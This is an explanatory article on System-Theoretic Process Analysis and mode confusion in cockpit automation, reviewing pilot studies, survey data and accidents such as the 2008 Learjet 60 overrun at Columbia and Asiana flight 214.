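# System-Theoretic Process Analysis in Aviation and Human-Autonomy Teams, and the Problem of Mode Confusion

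## Cockpit automation, modes and hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out how a system could cause harm, ideally while engineers can still change its design. Analysts start with the commands that people or computers give, and look for the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous. Most older methods start with parts that might break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed STPA in the 2000s from her theory of accidents, System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which she sets out in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She and her MIT colleague John Thomas later wrote a practical handbook on STPA (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

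The crew of a modern airliner spends much of a flight supervising computers, and some crews have got into serious trouble because they misunderstood what the computers were doing. Researchers call this mistake mode confusion. It can happen in an aircraft with no faults, so it is hard to analyze with methods that work by looking for faults.

### What the automation does

The autopilot moves the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, and the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The two have to work together because an aircraft can hold a given speed by changing either its thrust or its pitch. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (Thomas, 2020) describes one such pairing on the Boeing 777. The autopilot controls speed with the elevators, while the autothrottle stays in HOLD mode until one of a few conditions is met, such as the aircraft reaching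 its target altitude.

The flight management system sits above the autopilot and autothrottle. This computer stores the planned route with its altitude and speed limits, calculates a path that fits them, and passes targets to the other two systems. Pilots can bypass it for an immediate change of heading or altitude by using the knobs and buttons of the mode control panel. To change the route, they type into the flight management system through a keypad and screen. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe write in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* that together these systems can control nearly everything a normal flight requires, and that they have made navigation more precise and reduced problems from pilot fatigue.

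The flight mode annunciator is the cockpit display that shows the active and armed modes of the autopilot and autothrottle as short codes, such as ALT or VSP. An armed mode will become active when a particular condition is met.

### Modes and mode confusion

A mode is one of an automated system's mutually exclusive sets of behaviour. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to turn on the DVD player, but the button, though working correctly, turns off the television because the remote is still in television mode.

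*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) recounts a cockpit example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Air traffic control had cleared one crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft neared that height, the autopilot automatically entered altitude capture mode, which flies a smooth level-off, and disarmed the original setting. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel. In vertical speed mode, that wheel only changes the rate of climb, but in altitude capture mode, turning it cancelled the capture and returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode, with nothing armed to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute, the captain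 said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The setting had in fact armed, but the autopilot had disarmed it on entering capture mode. The captain intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Four terms help to describe what happened, and they are easy to run together.

Mode awareness is knowing which mode the automation is in and what it will do next. The captain lost this awareness in a tenth of a second, which is too little time to read a display.

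Mode confusion is a false belief about which mode the automation is in or what a mode does. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to difficulty in identifying the current mode, understanding its behaviour and predicting what follows. A pilot can therefore read the annunciator correctly and still have mode confusion.

An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, found that crews generally discover their misunderstanding from the movement of the aircraft, when it flies through an altitude or past the point where it should have begun to descend, and rarely from the displays. Confusion may therefore last a long time before a surprise ends it, and in some accidents the surprise came too late. Surprises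 can also have other causes, such as an unnoticed sensor failure.

An indirect mode change is one that the automation makes without a direct command from the operator. Pilots rely on one such change, the switch to altitude capture, every day. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, describes a less welcome example in a model flight management system based loosely on that of the MD-11 airliner, with many invented details. If the aircraft descends too fast towards an altitude with a speed limit, the system flies level until the speed has dropped to three knots below the limit, then resumes the descent. The flight mode annunciator does not change, though a message about the speed appears on another screen.

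Researchers use these terms more loosely than defined here. Rushby and colleagues treat mode confusion as one kind of automation surprise, while Mauro and colleagues list lack of mode awareness, mode confusion and automation surprise as three names for one class of problem. Separating them is useful to a hazard analyst because a designer can remove an indirect mode change from the software but can only influence what a pilot believes.

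### Methods that look for failures

Engineers have two standard ways of looking for potential problems in a design. One is failure modes and effects analysis, where "mode" means a way of failing. The analyst starts with the components and lists the ways each could fail and what each failure would do to the system.

In a fault tree analysis, an analyst puts the unwanted event at the top, writes its possible causes beneath it, and joins them with AND and OR, continuing downward until she reaches basic failures whose rates she knows. If two independent failures have probabilities *p* and *q*, the probability that both occur (AND) is *pq*, and the probability that at least one occurs (OR) is *p* + *q* − *pq*. Two independent pumps that each fail on one flight in 10,000 will both fail on one flight in 100 million, which is why aircraft carry backups for so many components.

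All this assumes that parts fail at random and behave the same way in the whole system as they do alone. Leveson and Thomas accept that these assumptions held well enough for the electromechanical systems of the past. But software does not wear out, and a flaw in it produces the same wrong behaviour every time the triggering inputs occur. One of their examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that its landing sensors would produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had included this in the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved normally and the software had met its specification, so there was no broken part for a failure analysis to list.

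A second case, from Moscow in 2012, involved thrust reversers, the devices that redirect an engine's exhaust forward to slow an aircraft on the ground. A Tupolev airliner touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight-on-wheels switches did not trip, and without that signal the reversers would not open. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and called for high engine power. The aircraft accelerated and ended up against a highway embankment.

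Leveson and Thomas are promoting a rival method, and their case against the older ones is slightly oversimplified. An analyst can include "software shuts down engines early" in a fault tree, but she has to think of it first, and a list of components will not help her much with that. She also will not find a failure rate for it.

### The control loop, and the Learjet at Columbia

STAMP treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not a component has failed. Its basic unit is a control loop, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback about the result. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which is its set of beliefs about the current state of the process and how that state can change, and chooses its next command based on that model. A human controller's process model is usually called a mental model. Rodriguez and colleagues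 point out that a pilot needs two mental models, one of the aircraft and one of the automation she uses to fly it.

In an accident on 19 September 2008 at Columbia, South Carolina, such a loop went wrong in two places at once. *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence. A chartered Learjet 60 with two pilots and four passengers was taking off at night on tyres about 36 per cent below their proper pressure. A second and a half after the first officer called V1, the speed beyond which a crew should nearly always continue the takeoff, a tyre began to break up. The first officer said "go". The captain reduced power, increased it again for about a second, and then committed herself to stopping.

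At first the thrust reversers opened fully, as she commanded, and the aircraft slowed. But pieces of tyre were striking the landing gear, which carried the wiring for the squat switches. These sensors detect the aircraft's weight on its wheels. About ten seconds after the first tyre failed, the damaged circuit changed its signal from "ground" to "air".

Because a reverser that opens in flight can make an aircraft hard to control, the designers had made the reversers close whenever the conditions for using them no longer held, including when the ground signal was lost. The reversers now closed while the aircraft was on the runway. The captain's levers stayed in the full reverse position, because on the Learjet 60 only electrical signals connect the levers to the engines. The reverse levers share an angle sensor with the forward thrust levers. With the reversers shut and the signal at "air",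 the engine computers applied the forward scale to the measured angle, and the engines went to nearly takeoff power. The aircraft was moving at about 123 knots with about 2,500 feet of runway left.

No warning came on in the cockpit. Some lights flickered while the reversers closed, and after that the only sign was that the reverser lights were out. The remedy was to push the reverse levers back to their stowed position. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2009) noted that this would be counterintuitive to a pilot who wanted maximum reverse thrust. About seven seconds passed before the first officer said "shut 'em off". The aircraft was still moving at more than about 100 knots when it left the safety area beyond the runway. It crossed a road, hit an embankment and burned, and both pilots and two of the passengers died.

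The computers and the captain were both controllers with false process models. The computers' model showed the aircraft in the air because its feedback came from a damaged circuit. As far as anyone can reconstruct, the captain believed the engines were in reverse because her levers were in the reverse position. Each controller gave a command that would have made sense if its model had been true. The accident is also a clear example of an indirect mode change, since the same lever position called for reverse thrust in ground mode and forward thrust in air mode, and the mode changed without any action by the crew.

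Thomas uses the accident in his teaching and stresses that the control system "operated exactly as designed". That is true of the computers, but other things failed, including the tyres, the wiring and the brake hydraulics. The NTSB named the operator's poor tyre maintenance and the captain's decision to stop after V1 as the probable cause, and listed the reverser design as a contributing factor. It could not determine whether the aircraft would have stopped in time without the forward thrust, but it concluded that the thrust made the overrun substantially faster.

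In January 2001, another Learjet 60 hit deer while landing at Troy, Alabama. The collision damaged a squat switch, the reversers closed, and the aircraft accelerated off the end of the runway. Learjet responded by adding the wheel speed sensors as a second source of evidence that the aircraft was on the ground. To guard against a reverser opening in flight, however, the engineers made the system use this second signal only after the aircraft had been in air mode for at least two minutes. The Learjet at Columbia carried the modification, but it made no difference because the aircraft was abandoning its takeoff and had never left the ground. The Learjet 45, a more recently certified model, has a better safeguard. If its reversers close unexpectedly, the control system moves the cockpit levers back to the stowed position and reduces the engines to idle.

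### The four steps of STPA

STPA turns this way of thinking about accidents into a procedure, which Leveson and Thomas divide into four steps:

1. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses to prevent, such as death or destruction of the aircraft, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.
2. She draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with the commands going down and the feedback coming up.
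3. She identifies the unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a stated context because a controller gives them, withholds them, mistimes them or holds them for the wrong duration.
4. She writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could fail to take effect.

For the Learjet, one hazard would be that the aircraft leaves the runway. An unsafe control action would be that the engine computers command more than idle forward thrust while the aircraft is on the runway and the pilot is commanding reverse. A false "air" signal would then be one of the first possible causes to investigate. This analysis is easy to write after the accident. Still, the third step requires a context for every command, and Learjet's modification of the reversers failed because it was sound for a landing but useless for a rejected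 takeoff. A related method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), is used for accidents that have already happened.

### Human-autonomy teaming

The control structure of an older cockpit is a simple hierarchy, with pilots at the top, automation in the middle and the aircraft at the bottom. In human-autonomy teaming, people and machines share a task and each can act with some independence. An autopilot that only holds the heading a pilot has set hardly qualifies, but a system that stops a descent on its own, based on the speed, comes closer.

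Woods and Sarter argued in 1998 that automation and people have to coordinate as "a joint system, a single team". They objected to blaming each accident on either human error or too much automation, and saw automation surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. In their evidence, the potential for surprise was greatest when three conditions combined: the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Better training and displays can reduce the gaps and strengthen the feedback. The first condition is harder to remove, because automation that needed an instruction immediately before every action would be no use as a teammate.

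## How pilots lose track of the automation: what studies found

Woods and Sarter drew their three conditions from a series of studies that began with pilots of the Boeing 737-300. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes the first three studies. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking for examples of times the flight management system had surprised them, and 135 replied. Sarter then watched ten crews over 15 simulator sessions as they learned to fly the aircraft. Finally, the two researchers designed an experiment based on the trouble spots from both studies. Twenty pilots each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen of them already flew the 737-300 for the airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training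 on the aircraft.

The pilots handled routine work well. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty changing a route, building a holding pattern or setting up an approach. Most of their trouble came during events that pilots rarely meet in service, and it had several causes.

### Gaps in the mental model

About two thirds of the pilots who answered the questionnaire agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Vertical navigation (VNAV), the function that flies the programmed climb and descent, drew the most complaints. Many pilots could not work out how the system calculated its path, so they could not predict what it would do next.

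In the experiment, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot, just before takeoff, how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On the 737-300, the autothrottle is still driving the thrust levers forward at that speed. If a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it, they will advance again. She can override the autothrottle without disconnecting it only from 64 knots. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one thought the step was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

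The results were not much better for leaving approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway. A pilot might have to leave the mode quickly if a controller orders a turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots did not know any way to do this, and another seven suggested at least one method that works and at least one that does not.

Some of the pilots who got the aborted takeoff wrong could describe the autothrottle's behaviour correctly afterwards. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that a person can recite but doesn't use when they matter. Other pilots hadn't realised there was a gap in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said after the flight. Sarter and Woods attribute this partly to the system's flexibility. It offers at least five ways to change altitude, so a pilot can fly normally for years using the few she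 knows well, without discovering what she doesn't know about the others.

How well pilots understand the automation also depends heavily on what it is doing. Mauro and colleagues asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events, and the share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19 to 86 per cent across the events. In *What's it doing now?*, a presentation of Boeing's research, Mumaw (2000) blamed the problem on training that taught pilots how to operate the automation but little about why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode.

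### Indirect mode changes and weak feedback

Indirect mode changes can surprise even a pilot with a good mental model of the automation. Sarter and Woods received 28 reports of them, most involving vertical speed mode. If the pilot sets a rate of climb or descent that takes the airspeed outside its target range, the autopilot switches to another mode to protect the speed. The rate of climb or descent may then change sharply without any action by the crew.

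Events outside the aircraft can also trigger a mode change. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a Boeing 737-700 captain whose aircraft was turning to a heading of 325 degrees when it hit another aircraft's wake. The jolt switched the autoflight system from heading select, which stops a turn at the chosen heading, to control wheel steering, which does not. Neither pilot noticed the change, and the aircraft was about 70 degrees off course when a controller corrected them.

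The flight mode annunciator is meant to guard against this. In a 1995 simulator experiment that Rosenkrans describes, researchers triggered uncommanded vertical mode changes while the annunciator worked normally. Eleven of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended flight path.

Feedback can be weak in other ways. The annunciator shows the mode, but to know what the aircraft will do next, a pilot may also have to combine information from the map, the settings on the mode control panel and several pages on the flight management system's screen. The only sign of some events is that something disappears from a display. When Sarter and Woods simulated the loss of the glideslope, the beam that guides the descent, its indicator and the guidance bars vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

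### Delayed effects and the other pilot

With simpler automation, a pilot who made a wrong setting usually saw the result soon enough to connect the two, but a flight management system can store an instruction and act on it much later. One crew in the 1993 survey had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did so without updating the cruise altitude in the computer. Nothing seemed wrong until the aircraft stayed level at the point where it should have begun to descend. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started down, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft to its maximum speed.

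Changing the cruise speed could mislead pilots in a similar way. The 737-300's computer did not copy the new speed to the page that governed the descent, so a crew that had slowed down in cruise could find the aircraft speeding up when they expected it to slow.

The automation also takes instructions from two pilots. Either pilot can change a setting without the other's agreement, and the effect of the next input may depend on what the other pilot did earlier. Sarter and Woods thought this was especially awkward when two experienced pilots had different habits. Their evidence for this is thin, since pilots in the experiment flew with an instructor rather than with each other. But incident reports do contain examples of one pilot's input affecting the other, some of them accidental. Rosenkrans quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer was cleaning his fingers and the controls with a wet wipe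 and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into climb mode. The aircraft rose about 300 feet, and light turbulence masked the climb from both pilots until the altitude alert sounded.

Airlines rely on the monitoring pilot to catch what the flying pilot misses. Jarvis, in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, measured where both pilots looked during 375 segments of manoeuvring before the final approach. With the autopilot engaged, the flying pilot's average time on the attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, fell from about 213 seconds to 48. The monitoring pilot should have covered this gap but also looked at the display less, for about 40 seconds instead of 59, and both pilots spent more time on the navigation display.

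### Errors of commission and omission

Psychologists first studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, which do nothing until the user acts. Users of these devices make errors of commission, meaning they do something that would be right in one mode while the device is in another. The captain who turned the vertical speed wheel in altitude capture mode made this kind of error.

Sarter and Woods argued that errors of omission, in which the pilot fails to step in when the automation is doing something she does not want, become much more important when automation can act alone. The crew that overshot its heading after the wake encounter made this kind of error. Errors of omission are harder to catch than errors of commission. When a pilot presses a button, she and her colleague have an occasion to check the result, but when the aircraft quietly changes mode, they have no particular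 moment to check.

The two researchers later ran a full-mission simulation on the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its day. Mode errors and surprises still occurred, and there seemed to be more situations in which pilots could intervene late or not at all, possibly because the A320's automation acted more independently and its parts were more closely coupled.

On 11 occasions in the 737-300 experiment, pilots entered a new target but forgot to engage a mode that would fly to it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that some pilots were treating the computer like a colleague, who would know without being told to fly to the new altitude. Experience seems to prevent this kind of mistake fairly well, but it helped less with the rare events. The two groups differed greatly on only three of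 the other tasks.

### What eye-tracking adds

Researchers also wanted to know how much pilots look at the annunciator. Mumaw and his Boeing colleagues worked with NASA and with Sarter and Christopher Wickens, then at the University of Illinois. They recorded the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, on a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. An experimenter acted as the second pilot. At three points the researchers made the annunciator show a false mode change, twice for pitch and once for the autothrottle, to see whether the pilot would notice. They also removed the glideslope indication, and after the flight they tested each pilot's understanding of the automation.

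*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* (Albano, Fregnani and Andrade, 2022) summarizes a 2001 report by Mumaw and colleagues, in which pilots typically spent less than 5 per cent of their viewing time on the annunciator and did not seem to value it much. The low figure is not alarming in itself, because the codes are short and change only occasionally. It would be more useful to know how often pilots looked soon after a change.

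*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites earlier experiments in which pilots looked at an indication without noticing or understanding it. It also warns that operators may know something they have not looked at directly. Albano and colleagues describe a theory by Polson and Javaux that would explain some of this. In the theory, pilots learn with experience the whole pattern of cues that accompany a mode engaging, including throttle movement and changes on other displays, and they use that pattern along with the annunciator. Relying on the pattern is reasonable, but it will fail when two modes look much the same at first.

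Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 conference paper by Daniel Boorman and Mumaw, both of Boeing, according to which pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of annunciated mode changes, even though the display briefly draws a green box around each new mode. The passage attributes the figure to "Boeing research" without naming a study or giving the number of pilots or the test for "undetected". The figure may come from the 747-400 experiment, which Mumaw also worked on, but that is a guess. It also does not distinguish changes that pilots had just commanded, and hardly needed to check, from changes that would take the aircraft somewhere they did not expect. It is best treated as the manufacturer's own estimate that pilots often miss mode changes.

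### How often it happens in service

Simulator studies show what can go wrong when researchers deliberately create problems, but they cannot show how often it happens in ordinary flying. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three automation surprises a year. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used the same survey and reported that 90 per cent of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state and that only one caused any damage. On these figures, a pilot would have a surprise serious enough to report about once in three years.

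Albano and colleagues asked 145 pilots in Brazil similar questions. About four fifths of them flew the Boeing 737. The pilots reported an average of 2.01 ± 0.40 episodes of mode confusion a year. A third reported none in the past year, and pilots with fewer flight hours reported more. When asked which modes had confused or surprised them, pilots most often chose three VNAV modes. They considered approach, go-around and descent the phases most prone to confusion.

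(This survey has also circulated under another name. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, a news summary, credits a survey of 145 pilots with an average of two mode confusions a year to a researcher called Joris Field. The numbers match the Brazilian ones, and the credit is probably a mistake. A researcher named Field did co-write one of the theories of surprise discussed below.)

The two rates are close, but they measure slightly different things, because the Dutch survey covered surprises in general and the Brazilian one covered mode confusion. Both relied on volunteers and their memories, and pilots can report only the confusion they eventually discovered. A pilot who was wrong about a mode for ten minutes, without consequence, may never have found out. Surveys therefore probably understate how often pilots hold false beliefs about the automation, even if they are roughly right about how often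 those beliefs cause a surprise.

*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) examined reports of automation events involving airline crews in 2012, taken from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US database of voluntary reports. Of the 558 reports found, 234 described a surprise. Only ten of the surprises were classified as unexpected mode changes. In 149, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed, which fits the finding that pilots tend to discover their mistakes from the movement of the aircraft. More than half of the surprises happened during arrival and approach, and 13 per cent in cruise.

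Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots had made an error operating the automation in 140 of them (66 per cent). In 73 of those 140, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth of the errors they were dealing with an equipment problem. Only 28 per cent of the errors had no outside trigger. When air traffic control changes a route or altitude late, the crew has to reprogram a complicated system in a hurry, often close to the ground and in traffic.

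The US government and the airline industry set up the Flight Deck Automation Working Group in 2006 to find out whether a decade of improvements had dealt with problems of this kind. In its 2013 report, the group concluded that they had not. According to Albano and colleagues, the group was concerned that mode confusion errors were still occurring and that pilots sometimes relied too much on automation and were reluctant to intervene. Avi-Go reports that the group found automation surprise in 23 per cent of the accidents and 45 per cent of the incidents it reviewed, and manual flying errors in 60 per cent of the accidents. These are shares of the cases reviewed, so they do not measure the risk on an ordinary flight. The group thought training was worth improving but wrote of the errors, as quoted by De Boer and Dekker, that "it has not been possible to mitigate them completely through training".

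Much of this evidence is old, and the 737-300 was an early example of its type. But Mumaw writes in *Plan B for Eliminating Mode Confusion* that the interfaces on the most recent airliners differ little from earlier ones, because a new design would add certification risk and training costs.

### Does lost mode awareness explain anything?

Accident reports and research papers often attribute crew errors to loss of mode awareness. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former pilot, is among those who think this explains nothing. If the only evidence that a pilot lacked awareness is that the aircraft surprised her, the phrase just restates the surprise in more technical language. De Boer and Dekker make the same criticism of "complacency" and "lack of situational awareness", which they consider to have "no explanatory power" and to lead to blaming the operator.

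Sarter and Woods can be quoted on both sides of this question. In discussing their experiment, they wrote that the underlying reason for the pilots' problems seemed to be a lack of mode awareness. Later in the same report, they described the broader concept of situation awareness as just a label for several mental activities, such as directing attention and tracking changes, and urged researchers to study those activities instead.

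De Boer and Dekker contrast two models. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed the first in 2010. They argue that automation that works well for a long time leads people to trust it too much, so they pay it less attention and lose awareness of the situation. They treat lost awareness as a real link in a chain of causes, and hold that an observer can judge a pilot's attention against some ideal allocation. Rankin, Woltjer and Field, who proposed the second model, argue that people always interpret what they see through a frame, a working idea of what is going on, and keep that frame until the mismatch with events becomes too large. People feel surprise when the frame fails. In this model, surprise is a normal part of making sense of events and does not necessarily mean the pilot was careless.

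De Boer and Dekker used three results from the Dutch survey to choose between the models, starting with trust. Parasuraman and Manzey expect even one failure to reduce a person's trust considerably, but 106 of the 180 pilots who described a surprise said their trust had not changed, and only 17 reported a large fall. This is probably the best evidence of the three, although the pilots rated their own trust after the event.

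When De Boer and Dekker asked the pilots who had discovered the problem, 89 per cent said they had noticed it themselves. This conflicts with the idea that complacency keeps growing until something contradicts it, because De Boer and Dekker reason that an alarm or a colleague would then usually have to alert the pilot. But the questionnaire had asked pilots to recall the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and people who say that have already noticed a problem. In the incident reports Trippe and Mauro studied, by contrast, air traffic control spotted the problem before the pilots or at the same time in 69 per cent of the course deviations. These reports may overrepresent such cases, since pilots have more reason to report a deviation that a controller has seen.

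The last comparison, of causes, is the weakest. Pilots blamed a system malfunction in 63 per cent of the events. De Boer and Dekker argue that true malfunctions are rare in certified aircraft, so most of these answers must reflect a poor understanding of the system, which supports the second model. They may be right, but they replace what the pilots said with what they think the pilots meant. The percentages also have different bases. Too much trust appears as a minor cause at 12 per cent, but that is 38 mentions out of the 315 reasons pilots gave, whereas the figure for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. Counted by event, too much trust comes to 21 per cent.

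The Brazilian pilots answered a similar question differently. The causes they named most often were lack of situational or mode awareness and high workload, with 41 mentions each. System malfunction came fifth, with 27. Dekker could fairly reply that attributing mode confusion to a lack of mode awareness illustrates his point.

A better test would need to measure awareness independently of the error it is supposed to explain. One existing technique is to freeze a simulator at random moments, blank the displays and ask the pilot what is happening. Sarter and Woods objected that the pilot can learn from the questions what is important. They preferred to plant events that an aware pilot would react to, and to interview the pilot afterwards. They admitted that this method assumes a direct link between awareness and performance, which is the point in dispute.

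Researchers could test the two models by building on the design of the 747-400 experiment, which combined false annunciations with eye-tracking and a test of knowledge. This combination would let them distinguish pilots who never looked at a change, pilots who looked without taking it in, and pilots who saw the new mode but misunderstood it. They could then vary how long the automation had behaved perfectly before the change. Parasuraman and Manzey's model would gain support if pilots looked less often as that period grew, and much more often after a single failure. The other model would gain support if pilots looked just as often throughout but read the new code as whatever they had been expecting to see.

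## Reconstructing accidents in which crew and automation disagreed

Accident investigators have to work out what each person believed from recordings of what the aircraft did and what the crew said, and sometimes from the memory of a pilot who survived. They cannot stop the flight and ask the pilot what she thinks is happening, as researchers can in a simulator.

CAST is the STAMP method for doing this. Basnight (2025), in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, sets out its five steps:

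1. The analyst gathers the basic facts: the losses, the hazards that led to them, the constraints that should have prevented them, and a timeline with the questions that each event raises.
2. She draws the control structure as it stood at the time, from the aircraft up through the crew and their organisation to the manufacturer and the regulator.
3. She examines each controller to find out what it contributed to the loss and why.
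4. She looks at the whole structure for weaknesses in how the controllers worked together.
5. She recommends changes to the structure.

In the third step, the analyst asks why each controller's action seemed right at the time. *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, assumes that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. For each controller, the analyst records its safety responsibilities, unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted.

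The lecture's example is Comair flight 5191, which took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, and 49 of the 50 people aboard died. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The unlit runway might have warned the pilots, but they believed that "lights were out all over the place." Their chart did not show how construction had changed the taxi route. The airport had faxed the airline a notice about the change, but staff there did not pass it on because they relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices. The tower had left some of them out. An analyst would find that last gap only by comparing what the airline and the tower expected of each other, which is the purpose of the fourth step.

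### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, hit the seawall in front of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) gives a detailed timeline drawn from the NTSB's full report.

The pilot flying was a trainee captain with nearly 9,700 hours of experience, but only about 33 of them in the 777. The captain beside him was working as an instructor for the first time, and a relief first officer was watching from the jump seat. The weather was clear, but the runway's glideslope was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, reports that the trainee had never done this outside a simulator and felt stressed about it. Asiana's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot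 on down to 1,000 feet.

Two modes, flight level change and HOLD, were central to the accident. In flight level change mode, the pilot sets a target altitude and a speed. The autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle supplies climb thrust if the target is above the aircraft and idle thrust if it is below. HOLD is an autothrottle mode that leaves the thrust levers where they are. According to Cox, who led the NTSB's work on operational factors in the accident, HOLD is convenient because it lets pilots adjust the thrust for a moment by moving the levers, without first disconnecting the autothrottle as they had to on older airliners.

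HOLD is safe as long as something else is controlling the speed. According to an article from Informa Markets, the autothrottle enters HOLD in any normal idle descent in flight level change mode, two seconds after the levers reach idle. Flight 214 was descending in this state at 210 knots seven minutes before the crash.

The difficulties began when air traffic control told the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until five miles from the airport. The autopilot raised the nose to slow down, the descent rate fell to 300 feet per minute, and the aircraft drifted above its proper path. The trainee switched to vertical speed mode and set a descent rate of 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow even to stop the drift. About nine miles out, the aircraft was 900 feet too high. "This seems a little high," the instructor said. The trainee increased the rate to 1,500 feet per minute, but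 went back to 1,000 while the aircraft was still well above the path.

With 5.4 miles to go, the aircraft was 450 feet too high. When Boeing test pilots later flew the approach from there in a simulator, they could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on descent rate. At about this point in the accident flight, the trainee set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the published missed-approach altitude, which the aircraft would need if the crew abandoned the landing.

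Leveson, in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, draws accidents such as the one in Moscow with the pilot's beliefs beside the software's. The last five miles of flight 214 fit a similar layout:

| Moment | What the crew believed | What the automation was doing |
|---|---|---|
| The trainee selects flight level change mode | The trainee expected a steeper descent. He had apparently forgotten the 3,000-foot setting. He did not announce the change. | The target altitude was above the aircraft, so the autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle advanced the levers to climb. |
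| He disconnects the autopilot and pulls the levers to idle | He thought the autothrottle would go back to controlling speed. None of the three pilots noticed the new mode on the annunciator. | The autothrottle changed to HOLD. With the autopilot off too, no automatic system was controlling speed. |
| 1,300 feet, 165 knots: he sets a target of 137 knots | He expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft at 137 knots. | The autothrottle stayed in HOLD, and the new target had no effect on thrust. |
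| 500 feet, 137 knots | The speed was on target and the path nearly so. Soon afterwards the instructor said, "on glidepath, sir". | The autothrottle was still in HOLD. The engines were at 24 per cent of full fan speed, when the approach needed about 56, and the aircraft was slowing rapidly. |
| 219 feet: the instructor says, "It's low" | The trainee apparently took this to mean the flight path and raised the nose, still relying on the autothrottle for speed. | The autothrottle was still in HOLD, and raising the nose slowed the aircraft further. |
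| About 90 feet, 110 knots: the instructor says, "speed" | The instructor had recognised the problem and pushed the levers forward. | The engines began to speed up from idle, too late to avoid the seawall. |

The evidence for the trainee's beliefs is unusually good because he survived. He told investigators that he thought the autothrottle was "always working" and would keep the selected speed even after he had moved the levers by hand. The NTSB's William Bramble, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, said the trainee also counted on the "wake-up" feature to keep the speed safe. On the 777, this feature turns a disconnected autothrottle back on if the aircraft gets too slow, but it does not work in HOLD. The trainee's mental model was therefore close to correct and would have been adequate on most flights.

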